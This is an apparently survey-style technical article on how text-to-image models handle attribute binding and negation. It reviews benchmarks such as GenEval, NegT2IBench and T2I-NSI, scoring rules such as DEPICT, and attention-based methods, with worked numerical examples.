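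*MultiBind* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measures which object an attribute came from. Image generators rebuild real group photographs from a reference picture of each person and a long prompt, and the researchers compare every generated person with every original. Suppose the originals of Ann and Bea have an appearance similarity of 0.3, and the generated Ann has a similarity of 0.7 to the original Bea. The increase of 0.4 suggests that Ann has taken on some of Bea's appearance. If the generated Ann is only less like her own original, the error is "drift" rather than a mix-up between people. The method needs a correct photograph for comparison, which ordinary text prompts don't have.

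### How benchmarks score binding

For colour, shape and texture, T2I-CompBench multiplies the probabilities that BLIP assigns to "yes" for questions about each object, such as "a red vase?". If an image swaps the attributes of two objects, both probabilities are low, but they are also low if both objects are missing.

GenEval tests attribute binding only with colours. Each prompt gives a colour to each of two objects, and the image passes only if both are right. CLIP picks a colour for each cropped object instead of answering yes or no, so the result can also show which colour an object was given in place of the one in the prompt.

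Some researchers now replace BLIP with a larger VLM. *Think, Plan, Paint* (2026) scores T2I-CompBench's attribute prompts from 1 to 4: 1 if the object is missing, 2 if it is present without the attribute, 3 if it mostly has the attribute, and 4 if it fully does. This separates missing objects from wrong attributes, though a swapped colour and a dropped one both get a 2.

The older tools may no longer work on good images. T2I-CompBench's colour score closely matched human ratings in 2023, but when Pramanik and colleagues tested it on images from six closed models, its Pearson correlation with human ratings of colour was 0.013. The correlation was 0.066 for GenEval and 0.232 for their own metric, SANEval. Most of the images had good colours, which leaves little variation for any metric to detect, and each figure comes from only 100 images. Even so, none of the three reliably measures colour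 in a single image from a recent model.

### Scores since 2022

*Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists GenEval results by skill for models from several years. The table also includes two human scores from the SANEval study, which used different prompts.

| Image model | Year | Colour binding | Source of score | Expected without binding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
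| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 0.17 | GenEval | 0.38 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 0.23 | GenEval | 0.56 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2024 | 0.60 | GenEval | 0.76 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 0.47 | GenEval | 0.45 |
| Imagen 3 | 2024 | 0.84 | People | – |
| GPT Image 1 | 2025 | 0.61 | GenEval | 0.79 |
| GPT Image 1 | 2025 | 0.97 | People | – |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 0.77 | GenEval | 0.73 |
| Qwen-Image with the paper's own method | 2026 | 0.86 | GenEval | 0.87 |

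The last column is a rough calculation that does not appear in the paper. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew both objects in 51% of GenEval's two-object images, and when it drew a single object, the colour was right about 87% of the time. If a second object did not affect colour accuracy, the model would pass about 0.51 × 0.87², or 38%, of the binding prompts. It passed 17%, and binding problems probably account for most of the gap between the two figures.

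Qwen-Image's actual score is about the same as its expected score, so its failures on these prompts could all be missing objects, plain colour mistakes or errors by GenEval. GPT Image 1 falls well short of its expected score, but GenEval is known to underrate some recent models, and people rated this model's colours very highly on the SANEval prompts. Many of those prompts have only one object, though, so the human score doesn't prove that GenEval is wrong.

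Binding errors reappear in more complicated prompts. Kamath and colleagues found that recent models handle attributes fairly well overall on GenEval 2, where a prompt can have three objects, each with a colour, material or pattern. Many of the remaining errors occur when a prompt gives different attributes to different objects and the model assigns them to the wrong ones.

### Colour, shape and texture

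These are the summary scores from the human ratings in the SANEval study:

| Image model | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Nano Banana | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Imagen 3 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Colour appears to be the easiest attribute to bind and shape the hardest, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Averaged over the six models, the summary scores are 0.90 for colour and 0.63 for shape. The average ratings on the original five-point scale are much closer, at 4.0 for colour and texture and 3.8 for shape. The two sets of figures can't both be simple averages of the same ratings.

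Low shape scores are also weak evidence of poor binding. SANEval's automatic scorer gave the six models an average of only 0.37 for shape on prompts with one object, where no other object could take the attribute. Adding a second object lowered this to 0.29. Most of the problem therefore occurs even without a second object, either because the models can't draw a familiar object in an unusual shape or because the scorer doesn't recognise the shape when they do. For colour, the second object lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60, and for texture it made almost no difference.

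### How attributes leak

Image models use attention to connect words to parts of the picture. At each denoising step, the model calculates how strongly each small region of the picture should draw on each token of the prompt. The strengths for one word across all the regions form its attention map. If the prompt asks for a red vase and some cups, the map for "red" covers the vase in a correct image. If it also covers the cups, they may turn red too, which researchers call leakage. According to *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026), most remedies treat leakage as a failure to route attention to the right place.

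This calculation doesn't force the map for "red" to match the map for "vase". Whether they match depends on what the model learned in training and on how much information the text encoder's vector for "red" contains about the noun that "red" modifies.

Attend-and-Excite (2023) finds the noun with the weakest attention during generation and adjusts the unfinished image so that this noun gets more. The method mainly aims to stop objects from disappearing, and it does not account for which adjective goes with which noun. SynGen (2023) uses a parser to find these pairs and aligns the attention maps of the two words in each pair.

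*DifFRACT* (2026) provides some direct evidence that leakage has a traceable cause. It traced the internal features behind the cup's blue colour for the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", and found that a few features for "red" also contributed weakly. Amplifying them turned the cup red for three of five starting noises. For the other two, those features weren't involved, and amplifying them coloured the background instead. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that leakage depends on the starting noise as well as the words.

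### Testing the attention account

If misplaced attention causes binding errors, then correcting the attention should fix them. Yamaki and colleagues tested several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses CLIP's text encoder, and on Sana, which uses the language model Gemma 2. These are the T2I-CompBench++ colour scores, all from BLIP:

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Sana |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.68 |
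| Attend-and-Excite | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Predicated Diffusion | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| SynGen | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| CCG Diffusion | 0.74 | 0.81 |

On Stable Diffusion, Attend-and-Excite achieves more than half of SynGen's gain without using any grammar, so many of the original failures were probably missing objects, which also lower BLIP's score. On Sana, Attend-and-Excite hardly helps, while SynGen still adds 0.12. This would be expected if the newer model usually draws both objects but sometimes gives them the wrong colours.

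CCG Diffusion, the researchers' own method, builds on Predicated Diffusion, which turns the prompt into logical statements about attention maps. For "a blue banana and a green vase", the statements are that both objects exist and that "blue" appears exactly where "banana" does and not where "vase" does, with matching statements for "green". At each step, the method adjusts the unfinished image to better satisfy these statements.

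CCG Diffusion finds the pairs with combinatory categorial grammar, which gives every word a category that determines what it can combine with. An adjective like "blue", for example, takes a noun on its right and forms a larger noun phrase. The method also strengthens the guidance for prompts with attributes and adds two ways of keeping the objects apart:

- It puts "On the left side, a blue banana. On the right side, a green vase." before the original prompt.
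- It pushes the attention for each phrase into its half of the picture.

Removing the added text lowered the colour score by 0.065 on Sana but only 0.021 on Stable Diffusion. Removing the push towards each half lowered it by 0.030 on Stable Diffusion and made no significant difference on Sana. Yamaki and colleagues suggest that Sana's text encoder, Gemma 2, represents the added instructions well, while Stable Diffusion's encoder, CLIP, represents them poorly, so the attention guidance has more to correct.

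A second experiment supports this explanation. In "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", either child could have the telescope. CCG Diffusion rewrites the prompt to allow only the intended reading, using nearly the same words in a different order. Without the rewrite, the share of images matching the intended reading fell by 18 percentage points on Sana and by 4 on Stable Diffusion, though the smaller drop was not significant. The two models differ in more than their text encoders, so the comparison can't prove that the encoder is responsible.

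These results support the attention account but don't show that the new grammar matters much for colours. CCG Diffusion's lead over SynGen on Sana is significant for shape but not for colour or texture. Placing the objects side by side also adds a spatial arrangement that the prompt doesn't specify.

Chen, Caldwell and colleagues (2026), in *CoBind*, propose that timing also matters, because the layout forms first, attributes attach to objects in the middle of generation, and details come last. Their method measures how much of the attention for "red" falls on each object and rewards the vase's share relative to the cups'. Strengthening "red" equally on both would gain nothing, so the method has to pull the colour towards the vase and away from the cups.

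CoBind is a reasonable hypothesis but has no results yet. According to the draft, the exact improvements will be added "after the experiments are completed", so its figures aren't evidence that CoBind works.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) offers indirect evidence about when binding errors arise. A diffusion classifier adds noise to a picture and checks which caption best helps an image model remove it. Attributes in the caption often moved to the wrong object, and on natural images this was worst around noise step 800. On the usual scale of 1,000 steps, that is about a fifth of the way through generation, while CoBind's binding stage runs from 30% to 70%. The errors may therefore begin before that stage, although results from classifying pictures may not carry over to generating them.

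Besides attention and text encoders, gaps in the training data may cause binding errors. Jeong and colleagues trained small diffusion models that received colours as codes instead of words. They left out up to 80 of the 100 possible combinations of a coloured sphere and a coloured cube from the training data, and accuracy on new combinations fell as more were missing. Rare combinations, such as blue bananas, may therefore stay difficult even with a perfect text encoder.

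### Where binding still fails

Binding is nearly solved for the best models when the prompt has two common objects of different kinds and plain colours. Binding is harder when the two objects are of the same kind. Chen and colleagues expect CoBind to have trouble with "a red dog and a blue dog", because the attention maps for the two dogs may merge early in generation.

Such prompts are also harder to score. SANEval stores attributes under the object's name, so for "4 green chairs and 2 red chairs" it may fail to record which chairs should be which colour. VLM judges could make similar mistakes. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests VLMs with questions such as "What color is the leftmost car?" and "What color is the car to the right of the red car?" Benchmark designers could use such questions to check a judge before using it to score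 crowded scenes.

Even strong closed models still have difficulty giving famous things unusual attributes. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) tested Google's Nano Banana Pro on one-of-a-kind things, such as the Moon. The model drew a pentagonal figure that wasn't the Moon when asked for a pentagon-shaped Moon, and it spread the pattern over the whole picture when asked for paisley-patterned Pyramids of Giza. Its average VQAScore on the benchmark was 0.82, which does not mean that 82% of its images were correct.

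## Negation

A negated requirement specifies what an image must not show, as "no spoon" does in the running example. Image models often draw the forbidden thing anyway. Some metrics also fail on negation and can give image D, which contains a spoon, a higher score than the correct image A.

### Negated prompts and negative prompts

Users can exclude something by writing the exclusion into the prompt, as in "two blue cups with no spoon", or by entering "spoon" in the separate negative-prompt field that many diffusion interfaces provide. Only the first method tests whether the model can follow a negation, because a negative prompt just names the unwanted thing and the sampling procedure steers the image away from it.

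The standard procedure adapts a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step, the model makes one prediction, P, from the prompt and another, N, from the negative prompt. The sampler then combines them:

Guided prediction = N + s × (P − N)

When s is greater than 1, the result lies beyond P, on the side away from N. Without a negative prompt, N is the prediction from no text.

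The two ways of excluding something can have opposite effects. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected 200 prompts for which FLUX.1-dev often draws something the prompt doesn't mention, such as a bathtub for "a bathroom". They then tried to remove it:

| Method | Images without the unwanted thing | Image quality (1 to 5) |
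|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 14.4% | 4.73 |
| "without …" added to the prompt | 3.9% | 4.77 |
| Negative prompt, standard guidance | 71.1% | 3.91 |
| Removal afterwards with Qwen-Image-Edit | 71.8% | 4.72 |
| Negative prompt, the researchers' method | 86.9% | 4.63 |

Adding "without a bathtub" to such a prompt therefore makes a bathtub more likely. The standard negative prompt works much better but damages the picture. The researchers' method limits the damage by subtracting only the part of the negative prompt's features that is perpendicular to the prompt's features. If the prompt's features are (1, 0) and the negative prompt's are (0.6, 0.8), the method subtracts a multiple of (0, 0.8), which leaves the first component unchanged.

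These percentages are for hard cases, because Ko and colleagues kept only prompts where the unwanted thing appeared in at least two of four images. A VLM judged whether it was absent, and its answers matched human judgments on 91% of 120 images.

Negation also seems harder when the excluded object is usually part of the scene. In *Negation without Confusion*, Park, Singh and colleagues (2026) contrast a bakery without bread, where the bread often appears anyway, with a room without bread, where it usually doesn't. They also report that FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 both score 0.250 for "without" and 0.762 for "no". Two models would be unlikely to match on both scores unless each word had only a few prompts, so the figures are weak evidence that "no" works better than "without".

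### Why negation is hard to measure

An image can satisfy a negated requirement by chance. If a model adds a spoon to 5% of its pictures of cups when the prompt doesn't mention spoons, it will pass 95% of the time even if the words "no spoon" have no effect. Showing that the words have an effect requires comparing the results with those from the same prompt without the exclusion, or from a prompt that asks for a spoon.

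An image can also wrongly pass a negation check by omitting the object entirely. A picture with no bench contains no wooden bench, but it doesn't match the prompt "a non-wooden bench". A checker therefore has to confirm that the bench is there before it checks the material.

Extra requirements make the comparison even harder. "A red cup with no spoon" mentions one more object than "a red cup", so a lower score could reflect the prompt's length instead of the negation. The judge may also misread the negation and fail a correct image or pass a wrong one.

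### The fixed-yes assumption

DSG and Soft-TIFA treat "yes" as the right answer to every question, which Ramos and colleagues call the fixed-yes assumption. This assumption is nearly always true of ordinary prompts. In the three human-rated collections they used, the prompt implied the answer "no" for at most 4% of the questions. For captions that only say what is absent, 87% of the questions had "no" as the implied answer.

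Suppose the question for the running example is "Is there a spoon?" A judge looking at image A might give "yes" a probability of 0.05. That is a good answer, because there is no spoon, but a fixed-yes metric would score the image 0.05. Image D would score about 0.95 because it wrongly includes a spoon.

One possible fix is to reword the question as "Is the scene free of spoons?", so that the right answer becomes "yes". This works only if the judge handles negated questions well, and many don't. *NegT2IBench* (October 2026) compared eight judges with people on 600 generated images, using either "Is the bench wooden?" with "no" as the right answer or "Is the bench non-wooden?" with "yes". All eight agreed less with people when the question contained the negation, with Cohen's kappa falling by 0.01 to 0.19.

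A judge that understands both a statement and its negation should always give them opposite answers. Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 77.5% of the negated statements, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for only 40.7%.

### DEPICT's agreement rule

DEPICT, the metric from Ramos and colleagues, keeps the positive question but works out the expected answer from the prompt. The judge answers each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone. The score for a question is the probability that the two answers agree:

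Agreement = P(yes from image) × P(yes from text) + P(no from image) × P(no from text)

For "Is there a spoon?", suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.05 from image A and 0.03 from the text. If the remaining probability all goes to "no", the agreement is:

0.05 × 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.92

For image D, with a "yes" probability of 0.95, it is 0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.97, or about 0.08. Now suppose that both images satisfy the other six requirements, with "yes" probabilities of 0.95 from the image and 0.97 from the text. The averages over all seven questions are:

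| Image | Fixed-yes score | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| A, no spoon | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| D, with a spoon | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The agreement rule reverses the ranking, so the correct image comes first. The judge may put some probability on words other than "yes" and "no", which lowers the score slightly because DEPICT doesn't rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1.

DEPICT also weights each question by the difference between the text's "yes" and "no" probabilities. The weight for the spoon question is 0.97 − 0.03, or 0.94. A question such as "Is there a tablecloth?", which the prompt doesn't settle, might get 0.5 for both answers and therefore a weight of zero. The weighting hardly matters in most cases, because such questions are rare. The final DEPICT score is the average of this weighted score and VQAScore.

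### Results on NegBench

NegBench tests whether a metric handles negated captions. In the part that Ramos and colleagues used, each of 5,914 real photographs comes with four captions, one of them correct. Some captions state what is present, some state what is absent, and hybrid captions do both. The metric scores each caption separately and passes if the correct one scores highest, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

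All the results below use Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. The last three columns group the photographs by the type of caption that is correct.

| Scoring method | All | Present | Absent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA (fixed yes) | 19.1% | 48.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| DSG | 34.7% | 73.1% | 10.7% | 18.1% |
| VQAScore | 84.7% | 88.5% | 84.4% | 81.0% |
| Agreement rule alone | 88.3% | 91.2% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
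| DEPICT | 86.9% | 90.3% | 86.2% | 84.3% |

Soft-TIFA and the agreement rule use the same questions and judge, so the rise from 19% to 88% comes almost entirely from the scoring rule.

Soft-TIFA does worse than guessing because it always treats "yes" as the right answer, which favours captions that wrongly say something is absent. Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with a table and no people. The correct caption, "a kitchen with no people", scores low because the judge answers "no" when asked whether there are people. The false caption, "a kitchen with no table", scores high because the judge answers "yes" when asked whether there is a table. This also explains why Soft-TIFA loses points when the correct caption has no negation, since the wrong captions may have one.

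VQAScore avoids the problem because its single question contains the whole caption, including any negation. It is only 3.6 points behind the agreement rule with this judge, but the gap is wider with weaker judges. With Qwen3-VL-4B, VQAScore got 49.9% of the "absent" cases right, compared with 81.4% for the agreement rule. Part of the agreement rule's advantage may come from DEPICT's text-only prompt, which includes an instruction to respect words like "without" and "no".

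The judge's text-only answers are reliable on these simple captions. When a caption said that something was absent, 96.8% of the judge's answers to questions about that thing matched the caption. Errors come more often from the judge's reading of the image. In one failure, the judge correctly inferred from the caption that there should be no bottle, but then gave a probability of about 0.7 that the photograph contained one. Using the same model for both answers adds another risk, because a shared bias can make two wrong answers agree.

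Fixed-yes scoring also fails on generated images. For the negated prompts in GenAI-Bench, Soft-TIFA's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.062 with human ratings, compared with 0.534 for VQAScore and 0.601 for DEPICT.

### Why whole-prompt verdicts did worse elsewhere

VQAScore's 85% on NegBench seems to conflict with *NegT2IBench*, where judges that answered one question about the whole prompt agreed poorly with people. The table gives Cohen's kappa for pass/fail verdicts on the 600 images:

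| Judge | One question about the whole prompt | Separate positive questions | Separate questions, negated where the prompt is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.482 | 0.743 | 0.665 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.484 | 0.695 | 0.526 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.482 | 0.697 | 0.541 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.353 | 0.690 | 0.502 |

NegBench only tests whether the right caption scores higher than three others. The kappa figures are based on passing or failing each image, with 0.5 as the pass mark, so poor calibration lowers them more.

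NegBench captions contain one or two claims about which objects are present, while NegT2IBench prompts contain up to four statements about colours, materials, sizes and positions. Whole-prompt scores from Qwen3-VL-32B correlated well with human scores for colour (Kendall's tau of 0.70), but less well for the four kinds of relation (0.38 to 0.48).

Negation itself doesn't seem to be the main problem. The same judge's whole-prompt scores had a tau of 0.46 for prompts with a single positive statement and 0.57 for prompts with a single negated statement. Each figure comes from 90 images, so the difference could be noise, but there is no sign that negation made the whole-prompt scores worse. The newer judge in the NegBench comparison may also explain part of the conflict.

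Both studies support asking separate, positively worded questions and using the prompt to determine whether each answer should be "yes" or "no". Similarity scores are a poor choice for negated prompts. CLIPScore's tau fell from 0.39 with one positive statement to −0.01 with one negated statement. NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on negated captions, did little better at 0.03.

### Negated colours, materials and relations

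*NegT2IBench* is also a benchmark for image models, with 4,800 prompts built from templates. The prompts negate properties instead of whole objects, as in "a non-red cup" or "the backpack is not above the parking meter". Each prompt contains up to two positive and up to two negated statements, so researchers can compare one positive statement with one negated statement while keeping the number of objects the same.

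A language model chose properties the objects could plausibly have, so the prompts don't exclude things that would never appear. An image passes only if every named object is present, so it can't pass because an object is missing.

The benchmark scores images much as GenEval does, but replaces GenEval's detector and CLIP with newer models. A cup passes as "non-red" only if the score for red is clearly below that of the best-matching colour. The benchmark checks relations with rules about position, distance, size and estimated depth, and a negated relation passes when its rule doesn't hold.

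These checks had a kappa of 0.72 with the majority verdict of three people per image, close to that of the best VLM judge. The researchers tuned the thresholds on 140 of the same 600 images, so the figure may be slightly too high. People also find negated statements harder to judge. All three agreed on 70% of the negated statements and 88% of the positive questions, though the positive questions include easy ones about whether an object is present.

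The researchers tested eleven open-weight model configurations on all the prompts, with four images per prompt. For prompts with one statement, average colour accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3% when the colour was negated. Accuracy fell by 17.0 points for material, 16.6 for size comparisons and 14.6 for direction. It hardly changed for nearness, going from 45.8% to 43.2%.

The colour result is worse than chance. A model that ignored "non-red" and picked one of the benchmark's ten colours at random would pass 90% of the time. Naming the colour probably makes it more likely to appear, much as "without a bathtub" produces bathtubs. The benchmark can't measure this directly because it has no control prompts that leave the colour out.

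These are the overall results for seven of the models on prompts with one statement:

| Image model | Positive | Negated | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% | 118.9 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | 72.8% | 29.0% | 101.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% | 102.7 |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% | 115.9 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 66.2% | 44.7% | 110.9 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% | 110.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% | 80.2 |

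The last column, which is not in the paper, adds the two pass rates to help show whether the negation had any effect. An image can satisfy "a red cup" or "a non-red cup", but not both, so if a model produced the same images for both prompts, the rates would add up to at most 100. The sum for FLUX.2-dev is well above 100, so the negation changed some of its images. The sums for FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image are barely above 100, which suggests that the negation had little effect on their images. The test is rough because the two sets of prompts aren't exact pairs, and it reveals little about Stable Diffusion 1.5, which may leave out many objects.

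A smaller drop doesn't mean a model is better at negation. Janus-Pro-7B scores almost as well on negated statements as on positive ones, partly because its positive score is relatively low, though it also has the highest negated score of the eleven models.

Across all prompts, 41.5% of the failed statements failed because the image showed something the prompt had excluded. Half of the benchmark's statements are negated, so the models violated about 49% of the negated ones. Accuracy also falls quickly as prompts contain more statements. With two positive and two negated statements, the best model passed 8.4% of the time.

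Changing the text encoder made little difference. Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder with NegationCLIP's raised overall accuracy from 14.5% to 14.9%, although the two versions also used different guidance settings.

The benchmark doesn't cover absent objects, as in "no spoon", and it uses only one English pattern each for attributes and relations. When the measurements are too close to show whether a relation holds, a positive relation fails but a negated one passes, so some passes rest on weak evidence. These cases make up 19.0% of the passes for negated relations and 55.5% of those about depth, which largely explains why depth was the only category where negated statements did better than positive ones.

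### Absent objects and paired prompts

T2I-NSI (November 2026) covers absent objects as well as attributes and relations. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) used language models to write roughly 760,000 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for something and the other excludes it, such as a desk with a lamp and a desk without one. They generated images for about 152,000 of the pairs with three open models, using the same starting noise for both prompts in a pair.

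Three models estimate how strongly the lamp is present in each image: CLIP, the VLM InstructBLIP and the detector Grounding DINO. The benchmark takes the median of their three values and subtracts:

Score = presence in the positive image − presence in the negated image

The ideal score is 1, and a score of 0 means the negation made no difference. All three models check both images for "lamp", so none of them has to interpret a negation.

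| Image model | Pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 1,200 | 0.093 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 717 | 0.090 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | about 152,000 | 0.038 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | about 152,000 | 0.031 |
| Midjourney v7 | 228 | 0.027 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | about 152,000 | 0.020 |

Gautam and colleagues tested the closed and open models on different prompts, so they also ran the open models on the closed models' prompts. GPT-Image-1.5 still scored about 3.5 times the open models' average, and Gemini about 3.3 times. Midjourney did no better than the open models. Prompt rewriting may account for some of the closed models' lead, since a rewriter can change "a desk with no lamp" to "an empty desk".

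The scores are hard to interpret because two of the three measuring models give nearly the same values for positive and negated images. CLIP's average value changed by at most 0.004 and the detector's by at most 0.011, compared with 0.09 to 0.16 for InstructBLIP. If an image model removes a lamp perfectly, InstructBLIP's value might fall from 0.95 to 0.05 while CLIP stays at 0.60 and the detector at 0.70. The median would then fall only from 0.70 to 0.60, giving a perfect result a score of 0.10. A score of 0.09 therefore doesn't mean that the model follows 9% of negations.

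Human raters could still see the excluded thing in 87.3% of the images that FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image-2512 made from negated prompts. They judged that the models both drew the thing when asked and left it out when told to in 6.2% of pairs, compared with 0.5% according to the automatic labels. Agreement between the human and automatic labels was close to chance (kappa = 0.09). The study has no human ratings for the closed models.

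Inversion, where the thing appears only when the prompt excludes it, was very rare. Automatic labeling produced five cases in about 456,000 pairs, and people found three in 600. The human figure is better evidence because a pair could be automatically labeled as an inversion only if its positive image had a very low presence value, and only about 0.6% of pairs met that condition.

This finding is compatible with the bathtub results. Gautam and colleagues compare "without a lamp" with a request for a lamp, while Ko and colleagues compare "without a bathtub" with a prompt that doesn't mention one. An object can be slightly less likely to appear when the prompt negates it than when the prompt requests it, and still much more likely than when the prompt doesn't mention it.

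The open models handled exclusions best when a different word expressed the negation, such as "dirty" in place of "clean". FLUX.2 [klein] scored 0.058 on these prompts and 0.027 on those with words like "no" and "not", while Qwen-Image-2512 scored 0.051 and 0.011. Users may therefore get better results by describing what should appear instead of the excluded thing, for example "empty shelves" rather than "no bread".

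### Newer models and practical uses

Neither benchmark covers the newest closed models. *NegT2IBench* tested only open-weight models, and T2I-NSI stops at GPT-Image-1.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Midjourney v7. Later models from OpenAI and Google do better on other difficult prompts, so they may also fail less often at negation.

Reliable exclusion matters most when a single unwanted object makes an image unusable. Gautam and colleagues give the examples of an advertisement that must not show children, a product photograph without logos and a scene without weapons. Ko and colleagues also list safety filtering and reducing bias in generated images as uses. Atom-level accuracy can hide such failures, so developers need to report exclusions separately for these uses. They also need to check each image with a direct question, such as "Is there a weapon?", to which the right answer is "no".
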